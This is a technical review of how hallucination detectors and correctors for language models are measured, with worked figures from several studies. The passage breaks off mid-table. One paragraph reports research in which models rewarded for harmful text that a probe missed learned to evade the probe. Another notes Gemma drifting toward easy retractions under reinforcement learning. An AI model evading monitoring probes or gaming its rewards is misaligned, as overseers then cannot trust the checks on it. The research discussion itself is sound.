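The Llama model and LettuceDetect were both trained on RAGTruth, which supplies all the texts in the "answers from a source" and "structured data" columns. Their lead in those columns is partly due to familiar data, and much of the 0.87 comes from flagging nothing in answers without hallucinations. The PsiloQA detector was trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, and it flags far too much text where hallucinations are rare.

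GPT-5-mini's mean rises from 0.50 to 0.69 when Huang and Lane score whole sentences, counting a sentence as hallucinated if any part of it is. Some of the rise comes from ignoring boundary errors within a sentence, and some probably comes from the higher share of positive cases, since one wrong word makes a whole sentence positive.

Huang and Lane also found that GPT-5-mini had flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 labelled spans, or 74.9%. They take this as a sign that many apparent failures are disagreements about boundaries. That is probably true of some, but partial overlap is the most generous way to count, and long flags are more likely to touch a labelled span by chance. The boundary differences were also large enough to matter to a corrector. Flags that were too long exceeded the label by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell short by 31, in a benchmark whose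 texts average only 10.5 hallucinated words.

### Matching flags with the help of a model

Prasad and colleagues, whose probes flag dubious claims in a Gemma model's answers, needed a matching rule that tolerates different boundaries. Their reference labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracts claims from each answer and checks them by web search. The probes cut the same answer into spans of their own. The researchers match the two sets in three phases:

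1. For each reference hallucination, they look for flags that overlap it by more than 50%, measured against the length of either span. If there are none, the detector missed it. If one of the flags contains the whole hallucination, the detector caught it. In any other case, a language model decides.
2. For each flag, they look for reference hallucinations that overlap it by more than 50%. The flag is correct if it contains the whole of one, and a model again decides the unclear cases.
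3. A model with web search checks every flag that overlapped no reference hallucination. If it finds the flagged claim unsupported, the flag counts as correct after all.

The 30-character flag from the earlier example is a hit under this rule, without a model's judgement. A 300-character flag around the same error would also be a hit, even though its IoU would be only 0.07. A flag on just 8 of the error's 20 characters would go to the model to be judged. The rule is therefore more lenient towards wide flags than narrow ones. This matters less for these probes than it might elsewhere, because they target single claims such as names, dates and numbers.

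Under this rule, recall is the share of reference hallucinations that the detector flags, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and one flag can match several hallucinations. Suppose an answer has four reference hallucinations and the detector raises three flags. One wide flag contains three of the hallucinations, another marks an error that Gemini had overlooked but the web check confirms, and the last marks correct text. Recall is 3/4 and precision is 2/3. Ordinarily both fractions would have the same numerator, the number of hits. Here the numerators differ because one flag matches three hallucinations and the other correct flag marks an error outside the reference set, which recall doesn't count.

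The web check can raise precision but not recall, because the errors it confirms are not added to the reference list. It also covers only flagged text, so an error that both Gemini and the probes missed affects neither score.

The difference matters when someone multiplies the number of hallucinations caught by a success rate measured per flag. A wide flag that catches three hallucinations triggers only one correction, which may fix one of them and leave the other two. In Prasad and colleagues' results, both counts are about five per answer, so the mismatch probably had little effect.

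### What a misplaced boundary does to a repair

Mulakkayala and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if any part of it overlaps a span that RAGTruth's annotators marked. By that standard, their system correctly flagged the whole of "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." But only "on March 26" lacks support, which is 11 of the claim's 63 characters.

All three of their repairs edited the whole claim. Deletion removed 52 characters of correct text along with the date. The replacement and the rewrite kept the possible prison term, but both dropped the arrest along with its date. A flag on the date alone would have allowed a smaller edit. The next table shows what would remain if a corrector deleted exactly the flagged text, assuming that the label covers "on March 26".

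| Flagged text | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Text after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "on March 26" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | She was arrested and could face 15 years in prison. |
| "was arrested on March 26 and" | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.39 | She could face 15 years in prison. |
| The whole claim | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.17 | None |
| "26" | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.18 | She was arrested on March and could face 15 years in prison. |
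| "on March" and "26" as two flags | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | She was arrested and could face 15 years in prison. |

The flag on the whole claim and the flag on "26" have almost the same F1, but they lead to opposite errors. With the wide flag, the corrector may delete or change the correct 15-year figure. The narrow flag protects the rest of the sentence but leaves the unsupported month in place. A rewriting model given only "26" might also replace it with another unsupported day. Mulakkayala and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any repair that contains a number, date or name absent from the source.

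The split flag scores almost perfectly by characters, and deleting both pieces gives the ideal result. But ToolHACE's rule counts it as one miss and two false alarms, because the pieces have IoUs of only 0.73 and 0.18. A corrector that rewrites each flag separately would make two edits where one was needed, and might change the month in one and the day in the other without checking that they form a sensible date. Merging neighbouring flags before the repair would prevent this.

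The most useful span measure depends on the corrector. If the corrector deletes exactly what the detector flags, character precision and recall show how much correct text it will remove and how much of the error it will leave. If the corrector receives the whole claim no matter which of its words the detector flags, counting partial overlap as a match may be enough, since moving a boundary within the claim would not change the corrector's input.

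## Combining recall, precision and repair into a net gain

Suppose a text contains N hallucinations. A detector with recall R flags RN of them. If the corrector has a success rate s, meaning it resolves a share s of the flagged hallucinations, it removes RsN of them.

The detector also raises false alarms. With precision P, the RN correct flags are a share P of all the flags, so there are RN/P flags in total. The number of false alarms is

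RN/P − RN = RN(1 − P)/P

The corrector damages a share h of the sound statements that the detector wrongly flagged, and h is called the harm rate. Subtracting the new errors from the resolved ones, then dividing by N, gives the net gain:

Net gain = Rs − hR(1 − P)/P

A net gain of 0.4 means the text ends up with 40% fewer errors than it started with. A negative value means it ends up with more.

The formula assumes that each flag covers one error, although a wide flag can cover several. It also assumes that s and h are the same for every flag. Obvious errors may be easier to detect and to repair, so repairs may succeed less often on the extra errors that a more sensitive detector catches. Finally, it assumes that a repair affects only the flagged statement, which may not hold if the model is still generating text.

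Finally, an introduced error counts as much as an original one. Someone who considers it w times as bad can replace h with wh. With deletion, for example, every correct flag removes an error, so s is 1, and every false alarm removes a sound statement, so h is also 1. If losing a sound statement is a quarter as bad as keeping a false one, wh is 0.25.

### Two detectors with nearly equal F1

The table compares two hypothetical detectors on a text with 100 hallucinations. Detector A catches most of them but half of its flags are wrong, while detector B catches only half of them but few of its flags are wrong. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the corrector resolves 60% of the hallucinations it receives.

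| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 90 | 2.6 |
| Net errors removed, h = 0.05 | 49.5 | 29.9 |
| Net errors removed, h = 0.6 | 0 | 28.4 |

B has a slightly higher F1, but A removes far more errors when the corrector rarely damages sound statements. When h is 0.6, A's 90 false alarms lead to 54 new errors, which cancel out its 54 repairs. B's result hardly changes because it raises fewer than three false alarms.

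The two detectors tie when

54 − 90h = 30 − 2.6h

which gives an h of about 0.27. More generally, A is better whenever h is less than about 46% of s. F1 can't show this because it contains no information about the corrector.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose a flag has a probability p of being right. Acting on it removes ps errors on average and introduces (1 − p)h, so it does more good than harm when

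ps > (1 − p)h, or p > h/(s + h)

The break-even precision is h/(s + h). When s is 0.6, it is 7.7% if h is 0.05 and 50% if h is 0.6. For deletion, it is 50% if losing a sound statement is as bad as keeping a false one, and 20% if losing a sound statement is a quarter as bad.

Whether to lower the threshold depends on how this value compares with the fraction of the added flags that would be correct. Comparing it with the detector's overall precision only shows whether all the flags together do more good than harm.

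Suppose A and B are the same detector at two thresholds, with B the stricter. Moving from B to A adds 40 correct flags and about 87 false alarms, so only 31% of the added flags are correct. If s is 0.6 and h is 0.4, the break-even precision is 40%. Lowering the threshold is therefore a mistake, because it reduces the net number of errors removed from 29 to 18, even though A's overall precision of 50% is above break-even.

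The 31% is an average over 127 flags, and the first few may have been worth adding. The best threshold is where the next flag has exactly the break-even chance of being right. If the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the statements with a score of 0.3 really are hallucinated, that threshold equals the break-even precision. Prasad and colleagues checked that their probes were calibrated in this way. For other detectors, someone has to label a sample of statements that score close to the proposed threshold and count the hallucinations.

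When hallucinations are rare, a corrector can introduce very few errors before it does more harm than good. In the peer-review experiment by Lin and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught 20 hallucinations and raised 252 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and raised three. A corrector that fixes 60% of the hallucinations it receives (s = 0.6) would resolve 12 of the 20 that Qwen caught, so it would do net good only if it introduced errors in fewer than 4.8% of the false alarms (h). With the same corrector, Qwen would yield a larger net gain than Claude only if h were below about 0.7%.

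### Recall or precision

The argument for favouring recall is that the corrector never receives an error the detector missed, but it can leave a false alarm unchanged. If the corrector compares each flagged claim with good evidence and keeps the supported ones, h is close to zero and the net gain is close to Rs, whatever the precision. Low precision then mainly adds expense and delay, because every false alarm requires another search or model call.

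This argument fails if the corrector can't distinguish false alarms from real errors. A program that deletes all flagged text can't, and neither can a system that acts on every flag during writing. Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* describes a detector that runs at each step as a model writes and steers the model away from tokens marked as unsupported. The detector's recall is at most 44.1%, so it misses many hallucinations, and its false alarms force the model into tokens it would not otherwise have chosen. With a corrector like this, whether acting on the flags helps at all depends on the detector's precision.

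A more cautious corrector may also leave some real errors alone. Suppose a stricter instruction lowers h from 0.3 to 0.05 but also lowers s from 0.6 to 0.5. With detector A, the number of errors removed rises from 27 to 40.5. With detector B, it falls from about 29 to 25, because B raises so few false alarms that there was little harm to prevent. The best corrector therefore depends on the detector, and tuning each separately can give a worse result than tuning them together.

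### An early test with GPT-3.5

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, reported detection, repair and damage separately, so the formula can be compared with a measured result. They had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each themselves, using web searches. Their system works on one sentence at a time:

1. The model lists the key concepts in the sentence it has just written, such as a birthplace or a year.
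2. For each concept that it gave a low probability while writing, the model writes a yes/no question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
3. The system searches the web, and the model answers the question from the results.
4. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results. The new version goes into the article before the model writes the next sentence.

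To measure detection on its own, the researchers checked every concept, including those for which the model's confidence seemed high. They then applied the repair step to the flagged sentences and counted how many got better or worse.

| Measurement, by sentence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Recall | 86.0% |
| Precision | 61.8% |
| Sound sentences wrongly flagged | 48.0% |
| Success rate (s) | 57.6% |
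| Harm rate (h) | 3.06% |
| Hallucinated sentences, GPT-3.5 alone | 47.5% |
| Hallucinated sentences, full system | 14.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a recall of about 88%, which is the figure for single concepts. It also states that the repair step introduces no new hallucinations when a flag is wrong, although the measured harm rate was 3.06%. That low rate is uncertain because the researchers labelled only 750 sentences, and at most six were damaged (0.89% of those flagged).

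With these rates, the break-even precision is about 5%, far below the detector's 61.8%. Varshney and colleagues emphasised recall for this reason, and their figures support the choice. A detector that wrongly flags almost half of all correct sentences would work poorly with a corrector that deleted every flagged sentence.

However, the rates do not explain the whole improvement. Multiplying recall by the success rate gives a gain of 0.860 × 0.576, or 0.495. There were 0.53 false alarms for each hallucination, and multiplying this by the harm rate gives a loss of 0.016. The predicted net gain is therefore 0.48, which would lower the share of hallucinated sentences from 47.5% to about 24.7%. The measured share was 14.5%, a net gain of 0.69. At a success rate of 57.6%, even a perfect detector and a corrector that did no damage would have left 20.1% of the sentences hallucinated.

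The most likely reason is that repairs improved the sentences that followed. The success rate measures repairs to existing sentences, but in the full system GPT-3.5 continued from the repaired text. If recall, s and h stayed the same, a final rate of 14.5% would require about 27% of new sentences to be hallucinated before repair, rather than 47.5%.

Varshney and colleagues argue that one hallucination leads to others, and they found that sentences were hallucinated more often when an earlier sentence in the same article was. This pattern could also arise without one error causing another, because a model that knows little about a topic will make mistakes throughout the article. Repairs could also help later sentences by adding facts from the web that the model can use. The researchers did not compare their system with one that repaired only finished articles, which would have shown how much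 later sentences gained from earlier repairs.

Other results make this explanation more plausible. When Prasad and colleagues reduced a Gemma model's hallucinations by 58%, they attributed 35 of those percentage points to placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, and only 13 to the corrections resolving the flagged errors. Varshney and colleagues also tested 50 questions that require combining two facts. GPT-3.5 got 54% of them wrong on its own, 38% wrong when it received search results with the question, and 26% wrong with the full system. More than half of that improvement came from the search results, without a detector.

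The failed repairs show why counting one error per flag is too simple. GPT-3.5 wrote that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. The corrector changed his birthplace to Grimsby and his birth year to 1909, which are both right, but said he began racing in 1935 instead of 1930. This counts as a failure because one error remains, although the corrector fixed the other two. GPT-3.5 also described "Harry S. Kennedy" as the 35th US president, and the corrector changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but no longer about the subject of the article.

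If s and h were constant, dropping the detector and sending every sentence to the corrector would raise the net gain from 0.48 to 0.54. Recall would be 1, and precision would equal the share of hallucinated sentences, 47.5%. The gain would rise because 19.6% of the unflagged sentences were hallucinated, well above the break-even precision of 5%. But the success rate would probably be lower for those hallucinated sentences. The detector missed them because the search results didn't expose the error, and the corrector would have to work from the same results.

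Some systems send every answer to the corrector. Anaokar and colleagues tested a version of their legal chatbot that passes each draft to another model call, which removes unsupported statements. In simulated conversations, this version averaged 0.45 hallucinations per turn, compared with 0.82 for the basic chatbot. They used their own detector to count the hallucinations and did not measure how many sound statements the editing damaged, so the net gain is unknown.

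### Checking flags before acting on them

A two-stage design is meant to combine high recall with high precision. A sensitive detector flags anything suspicious, and a more precise check then discards the flags that look wrong. The second stage can be slower or use more compute because it examines only the flagged text.

Suppose that a second check keeps 90% of detector A's correct flags and 10% of its false alarms. That leaves 81 correct flags and nine false alarms, so recall is 0.81 and precision is 0.90. The table shows the net number of errors removed, again with an s of 0.6:

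| | A alone | B alone | A with second check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h = 0.05 | 49.5 | 29.9 | 48.2 |
| h = 0.6 | 0 | 28.4 | 43.2 |

The second check helps a lot when the corrector often damages sound text, but it slightly reduces the gain when the corrector is careful. Of the 90 flags the check discards, nine (10%) are correct. That is above the break-even precision of 7.7% for an h of 0.05, so the careful corrector would have done more good than harm by acting on all 90.

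A hallucination has to pass every stage to reach the corrector, so the stages' recalls multiply. In this example, 0.9 × 0.9 gives 0.81, and a third stage that kept 90% of the remaining correct flags would lower recall to 0.73.

The multiplication is exact only if the second recall is measured on hallucinations that the first stage flagged. Multiplying recalls measured separately on a whole benchmark can give the wrong answer. Suppose two stages each catch 80% of all hallucinations. Their combined recall is 64% if their misses are independent, 80% if they miss the same hallucinations, and 60% if they never miss the same one.

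HaluGate, a hallucination detector from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, puts a separate filter in front of these two stages. The whole system compares an answer with information that the model obtained from a tool, such as a database. In vLLM's example, the tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate uses three small models:

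- A gate reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs checking. It skips requests for poems, opinions and help with code.
- A detector marks each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated and merges neighbouring marked tokens into spans.
- An explainer compares each span with the tool's output and decides whether the output contradicts it, supports it or does neither. HaluGate discards the flag if the output supports the span.

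The detector alone has an F1 of 0.59. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. vLLM relies on the detector for recall and the explainer for precision, so even a perfect explainer, which discarded every false alarm and kept every correct flag, would leave recall at just over half. With an s of 0.6, the net gain could not exceed about 0.32.

The other stages can only lower that recall. The gate classified 96.4% of prompts correctly in validation, but it could pass a higher or lower share of hallucinations to the detector. If the gate passed 96% of them and the explainer kept 95% of the correct flags, overall recall would be about 0.96 × 0.53 × 0.95, or 0.48. vLLM does not report recall or precision for the stages together. Lowering the detector's threshold from its default of 0.8 would probably catch more hallucinations but leave the explainer more false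 alarms to discard.

vLLM first tried to train a single model to find errors and sort them by type at once, but its F1 was only 0.217. The separate stages are also fast, adding a median of 76 milliseconds to an answer that typically takes 5 to 30 seconds to generate. When the model answers a factual question without using a tool, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and can only mark it as unverified.

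HaluGate can attach a warning to an answer, block it or just record the flag, but it doesn't rewrite the answer. Blocking a whole answer because of one false alarm does more damage than adding an unnecessary warning, so blocking calls for higher precision. *vLLM Semantic Router*, a 2026 paper on the software that includes HaluGate, says operators can set different thresholds for different kinds of request. They could use a strict threshold where a flag blocks the answer and a looser one where it only adds a warning.

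The legal chatbot's detector, HalluDetect, also has two stages, and Anaokar and colleagues did measure their combined performance. With Llama 3.1, HalluDetect raised about 0.7 false alarms per hallucination. HHEM 2.1 had higher recall but raised 2.5. Under the net-gain formula, HHEM's extra recall would justify its extra false alarms only if h were below about 9% of s. A corrector that resolves 60% of real errors would therefore have to damage fewer than 6% of the sound statements it receives.

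## Probes that trigger corrections in Gemma 3, worked through

Varshney and colleagues did not establish how much repairs improve the text that follows. Prasad and colleagues measured this in February 2026 by comparing answers written with and without the repairs inserted. They also counted the errors caught, the repairs that worked and the false alarms, so we can reconstruct their main result, a 58% cut in hallucinations, from these measurements.

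The model is Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The prompts come from LongFact++, a collection of requests for long factual answers. The test set has 999 of them, divided almost equally among biography, medicine, law and academic citations. Every prompt asks for as many names, numbers, dates and other details as possible, which discourages hedging. The average answer contains about 64 checkable claims, of which the original model gets about 17.5 wrong. Errors are probably less common in everyday use.

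The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, labels each claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. Only the unsupported claims count as hallucinations.

### From a flag to a repair

Two probes detect hallucinations. The first reads Gemma's activations at each token and predicts whether that token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. These predictions divide the answer into spans. The second reads the activations across a span and estimates the probability that the span's claim is hallucinated. A probability above 0.7 flags the claim.

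1. Gemma writes an answer, and the probes scan it from the beginning.
2. At the first flag, the system gives Gemma a new prompt, which presents the answer as a student's work and the flagged claim as possibly false. Gemma chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation. It has no web access.
3. If Gemma corrects or retracts the claim, the system inserts the continuation after it, and Gemma writes the rest of the answer from there.
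4. The probes scan the new text. The cycle ends when they find nothing more to flag, or when the answer reaches 30 repairs or its maximum length.

When a probe flags a false claim, Gemma leaves the claim in its answer and adds a correction after it. In one answer, Gemma cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. After the flag, it correctly added that no such book was known and that Valiant had published this work in research papers. Gemini graded the claim as fixed. In another answer, Gemma gave false names and occupations for the parents of the YouTuber PewDiePie. It then wrote that it didn't know their names and that the reader should check them. Gemini graded this as a successful retraction.

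### Training Gemma to make better repairs

The original Gemma was bad at handling hallucinated claims. Given claims of this kind from the training prompts, it tried to correct 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail.

Prasad and colleagues therefore trained two more probes to grade repairs, one for corrections and one for retractions, using Gemini's verdicts on about 630,000 examples. They used these grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Gemma wrote 32 candidate repairs for each flag, and the training made the better-graded ones more likely. Grading these repairs with Gemini and web search would have cost at least $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800 in computing.

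Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. After 60 steps, Gemma was retracting half of the caught errors and correcting less than 3%. To keep it from relying on retractions, the researchers capped the reward for retracting at 65% of the maximum and adjusted that reward during training, with a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

The finished system also uses the grading probes when it answers questions. Gemma again writes 32 repairs for each flag. The system picks the most common action, and the probe for that action selects the best candidate. This adds little to the final result, since the paper's figures imply a reduction of about 57% with a single repair per flag, compared with 58% with 32.

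A model trained against a probe might learn to evade it instead of improving. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses why this apparently didn't happen here. During training, the probes evaluated each repair using activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the trained model couldn't earn a higher reward by changing its own activations. Other checks withheld the reward from repairs that were unreadable or vague. The post also argues that honest behaviour was easy to find in this task, since Gemma could give the facts it had learned and otherwise acknowledge that it lacked the answer. By contrast, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful text that a probe missed, and the models learned to evade the probe.

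Gemini's grades of the final repairs are more direct evidence, because they did not depend on the probes. With one repair per flag and no repairs inserted into the text, Gemma resolved 17% of caught errors before training and 52% afterwards. Repairs that only fooled the probes would not have produced that increase.

### A validation AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 0.56

On validation data, the probe that scores claims had an AUROC of 0.94. In the final system, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of only 0.56. Two conditions had changed:

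- In validation, the probe scored claims whose boundaries came from Gemini. In use, it scored spans that the first probe had marked, which could be too long, too short or missing altogether.
- In validation, the activations came from the original Gemma. In use, they came from the trained model.

The change of model seems to explain little of the gap, and most of the misses had nothing to do with training. In the full system, the probes caught 62% of the original Gemma's hallucinations. They caught 61% of the trained Gemma's hallucinations when the system left the repairs out of the text, and 56% when it inserted them.

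The 0.7 threshold probably lowers recall too. A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 can still have low recall at a strict threshold. We can't tell from these figures how many errors the probes missed because of the threshold rather than poorly placed spans. The threshold did keep false alarms low. In the run analysed below, the probes wrongly flagged about one claim per answer among 49 that were not hallucinations, a rate of 2%.

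Of the errors that the probes caught, Gemma fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. In some of the mishandled cases, it added a second error. Gemma invented the title of a memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, then tried to correct itself by writing that he had never released a book, although he has published several. In another answer, it invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court case about tax, then suggested that the case didn't exist instead of retracting those facts.

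### Rebuilding the 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues ran each version of the system with three random seeds. The figures below are average errors per answer for one seed.

- The original Gemma makes 17.46 errors.
- The trained Gemma makes 15.65 if the system records its repairs but leaves them out of the answer.
- The trained Gemma makes 9.44 if the system inserts the repairs as it writes.

In the last case, the probes catch 5.23 of the 9.44 errors, and the repairs resolve 59% of those, or 3.08. The probes also raise 0.97 false alarms, and each of them counts as a new error. The number of errors left is

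9.44 − 3.08 + 0.97 = 7.33

The reduction is 1 − 7.33/17.46, or 58%.

To see where it comes from, let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be the three error counts in the list. Let C be the number of errors caught and A the number of false alarms, with s and h the success and harm rates as before. Then

Reduction = (E₀ − E₁)/E₀ + (E₁ − E₂)/E₀ + (Cs − Ah)/E₀

| Source of the reduction | Calculation | Percentage points |
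| --- | --- | --- |
| Training alone | (17.46 − 15.65) / 17.46 | 10.4 |
| Effect of repairs on later text | (15.65 − 9.44) / 17.46 | 35.6 |
| Direct repair, minus harm from false alarms | (3.08 − 0.97) / 17.46 | 12.1 |

Averaged over the three seeds, the contributions are about 10, 35 and 12.5 points, and the paper rounds the last to 13.

The net-gain formula from the previous section covers only the direct repairs. It gives a net gain of 22% of the 9.44 errors, or 12% of the original 17.46, when applied to the final answers. An estimate based only on recall, precision, s and h would therefore have missed almost four-fifths of the improvement.

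### How repairs improve later text

The 35-point improvement comes from comparing the same trained model on the same prompts, changing only whether the repairs stayed in the text as it wrote. We can therefore be fairly confident that inserting the repairs caused the improvement.

It's less clear why the repairs helped. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a repair may stop Gemma from building further false claims on the first one, or may make Gemma more cautious in general, as if it had learned from the text so far that accuracy matters.

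The first explanation seems incomplete, because inserting repairs helped even when most of them were inaccurate. The original Gemma's repairs resolved only 21% of the errors caught, but inserting them still lowered its errors by about a quarter. The trained Gemma's repairs resolved 58% on average, and inserting them lowered its errors by 39%. Better repairs seem to help more, but a large part of the effect probably comes from the interruption itself. The probes chose where to interrupt in both cases, so we don't know whether interruptions at random places would have worked as well.

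The original Gemma, with the probes and inserted repairs but no training, achieved an overall reduction of 31%, more than half of the headline reduction. The trained Gemma also achieved 31% when its repairs were not inserted into the text.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Training ran for the equivalent of two passes through the roughly 176,500 repairs that Gemini had graded as successful. The table compares the results in percentage points.

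| | Total | Training alone | Later text | Direct repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | about 0 | 33 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58 | 10 | 35 | 13 |

The two methods improved later text by similar amounts. Only reinforcement learning made Gemma's answers more accurate before any repair, even though it rewarded Gemma only for repairing claims. The fine-tuned model also took the easier option more often, retracting about three times as many errors as it fixed. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the evaluation of the fine-tuned model used only one seed. An earlier attempt that used only corrections raised the share of errors fixed by just 2 to 4 percentage points.

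### What a better detector or corrector would add

We can estimate the effect of each weakness from the same figures. In the next table, we change one part of the final system at a time and hold everything else fixed. We calculated these values from the paper's figures for the same seed; they are not experimental results.

| Change | Errors left per answer | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.33 | 58% |
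| The probes catch every error | 4.84 | 72% |
| Gemma resolves every caught error | 5.18 | 70% |
| The probes raise no false alarms | 6.36 | 64% |

Perfect recall and perfect repair would remove similar numbers of additional errors. The probes miss 4.21 errors per answer. If they caught all of these, Gemma would resolve 59% at its current success rate, removing 2.48 more errors per answer. Perfect repair would remove the 2.15 errors per answer that Gemma catches but mishandles. Removing false alarms would help less because there is only about one per answer.

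The 72% figure depends on the missed errors being as easy to repair as the caught ones, which is doubtful. The probes read Gemma's own activations, so they may miss an error because nothing in those activations distinguishes it from a fact. Gemma would then have to repair the claim from the same faulty knowledge.

The table leaves out any further effect of repairs on later text. If the probes caught every error, the system would insert more repairs, and Gemma might then make fewer than 9.44 errors to begin with. More repairs could also disrupt its later text or displace useful content. The calculations are therefore better for comparing the direct effects of the three weaknesses than for predicting how an improved system would perform.

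### Why every false alarm counted as harm

The option to maintain a claim should protect sound text from mistaken flags. In the same setup with inserted repairs, the original Gemma maintained 38% of the sound claims that the probes flagged, while the trained Gemma maintained none.

The reward rules probably explain the change. A good correction or retraction received a positive reward, but a repair that a judge read as maintaining the claim received zero, even if the claim was true. The grading probes were also trained only on repairs of hallucinated claims, so they had no examples of a correction that spoiled a true statement. After 60 training steps, Gemma was maintaining only about 5% of the true claims that were flagged.

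The loss may be smaller than it appears, because the original Gemma's choice to maintain a claim was a poor guide to whether the claim was true. It maintained 39% of the hallucinated claims in the training data and almost the same share of the sound claims flagged in the test. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of claims. But if most flags are right and a model can't tell which ones are wrong, it does best to act on all of them.

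Gemini labels any correction or retraction of a sound claim as "unstable", and the reduction formula counts it as a full new error, so the harm rate h is 1 in the final system. This is strict because it counts all such changes equally, however much damage they do. In one answer about contract law, the probes flagged a detail about a sculptor named Moreau, who had refused to complete a statue, and Gemma then wrote that no such sculptor was known. This interruption is irritating, but it does less damage than replacing a correct dose or date with a false one.

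With s at 0.59 and h at 1, the break-even precision is

1 / (0.59 + 1) = 63%

For the original Gemma, the success rate s was 0.21 and the harm rate h was 0.62, so the break-even precision was about 75%. Training lowered the break-even precision because the success rate rose enough to outweigh the increase in harm. The probes' precision of 85% is above break-even both before and after training.

If the probe's scores are calibrated in use, the weakest flags, which score just above 0.7, have about a 70% chance of marking a hallucination. Acting on them does more direct good than harm with the trained Gemma, but not with the original. A slightly lower threshold might help the trained model. If that model could recognise sound claims as often as the original did, without resolving fewer real errors, the break-even probability would fall to about 51% and the overall reduction would rise by about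 2 points.

### How much the result depends on the way of counting

Retractions count as complete successes, although they don't tell the reader the right answer. If they counted for nothing, the overall reduction for this seed would be 47% instead of 58%, and direct repair would contribute less than 1 point instead of 12. Giving them no credit would be too harsh, since a reader who learns that a claim is unreliable is better off than one who trusts it. But full credit is too generous in some cases. Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, when it had actually done so in 2019. In its retraction, Gemma said it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005, and Gemini accepted this. A reader could easily conclude that the Commission never blocked the merger.

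A second concern is that the 58% reduction in errors is based on Gemini's grades, and Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, using the same prompts and search tool. If Gemini wrongly labels a certain kind of claim as false, the probes learn to flag such claims, and retracting them then counts as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand with their own web searches, but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini.

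Answers also became less informative, dropping from 63.6 claims each with the original Gemma to 59.1 with the final system. The trained model still made 63.4 claims per answer when the repairs were kept out of the text, so training alone doesn't explain the drop. The repairs may have made the model more cautious, and they also use up part of the maximum length.

Counting errors per claim instead of per answer changes the result only slightly, from 58% to about 54% for the seed used above. How much of the improvement in later text came from leaving claims out is less clear. Inserting repairs removed about five claims and 6.2 errors per answer. If the missing claims were as error-prone as the rest, their absence accounts for only 1.2 of those errors, but it could account for most of them if Gemma mainly left out low-confidence claims. Leaving out false claims does improve an answer, but not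 in the same way as replacing them with true ones.

About 3% of the answers went off course after an early repair contradicted the premise of the question. One prompt concerned *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. Gemma began with a correct repair, but later retracted the whole case and wrote that it wasn't familiar with *Silverthorne*. It then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it. The researchers had trained Gemma to write repairs but not to continue an answer that contained them. They expect a stronger model and suitable training to solve the problem.

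These failures are too rare to explain the result. Even if the grader found no errors in any derailed answer, these answers would account for at most about 3 of the 58 points. But a user who asked about the case would get a nearly useless answer, and the average number of errors does not reflect that.

The tests of general quality leave a similar gap. The trained Gemma scored within about 2 points of the original on ten standard benchmarks, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 999 pairwise comparisons. But those answers contained no inserted repairs, while the version with the 58% reduction has about six interruptions per answer. Goodfire has put selected answers online with the flags and repairs highlighted. These give readers some idea of the interruptions, but they don't replace a test of whether people find such answers more useful.

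## What correction does to text that was already right

In the Gemma system, every correct claim that the model changed after a false alarm counted as one new error, no matter how small the damage. Two other studies from 2026 recorded in more detail what happened to flagged text in the final answers. One used medical answers, with every flag checked by hand, and the other compared three ways of repairing the same claims.

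### Cardiology answers checked against guidelines

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid tested a system on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Of their 160 questions, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for specific facts, such as a threshold for treatment. GPT-5.4 answers each question in six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines, and is told not to hedge. The detector, a smaller model called GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims, reads five guideline passages for each, and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the refuted claims, and the cycle repeats up to three times.

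The researchers compared four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 runs. In the first round of checking, GPT-4.1-mini raised 606 flags, many of them on the same claim in different runs. The researchers checked all 606 by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the hallucinations.

| Result of the hand check | Flags | Distinct claims |
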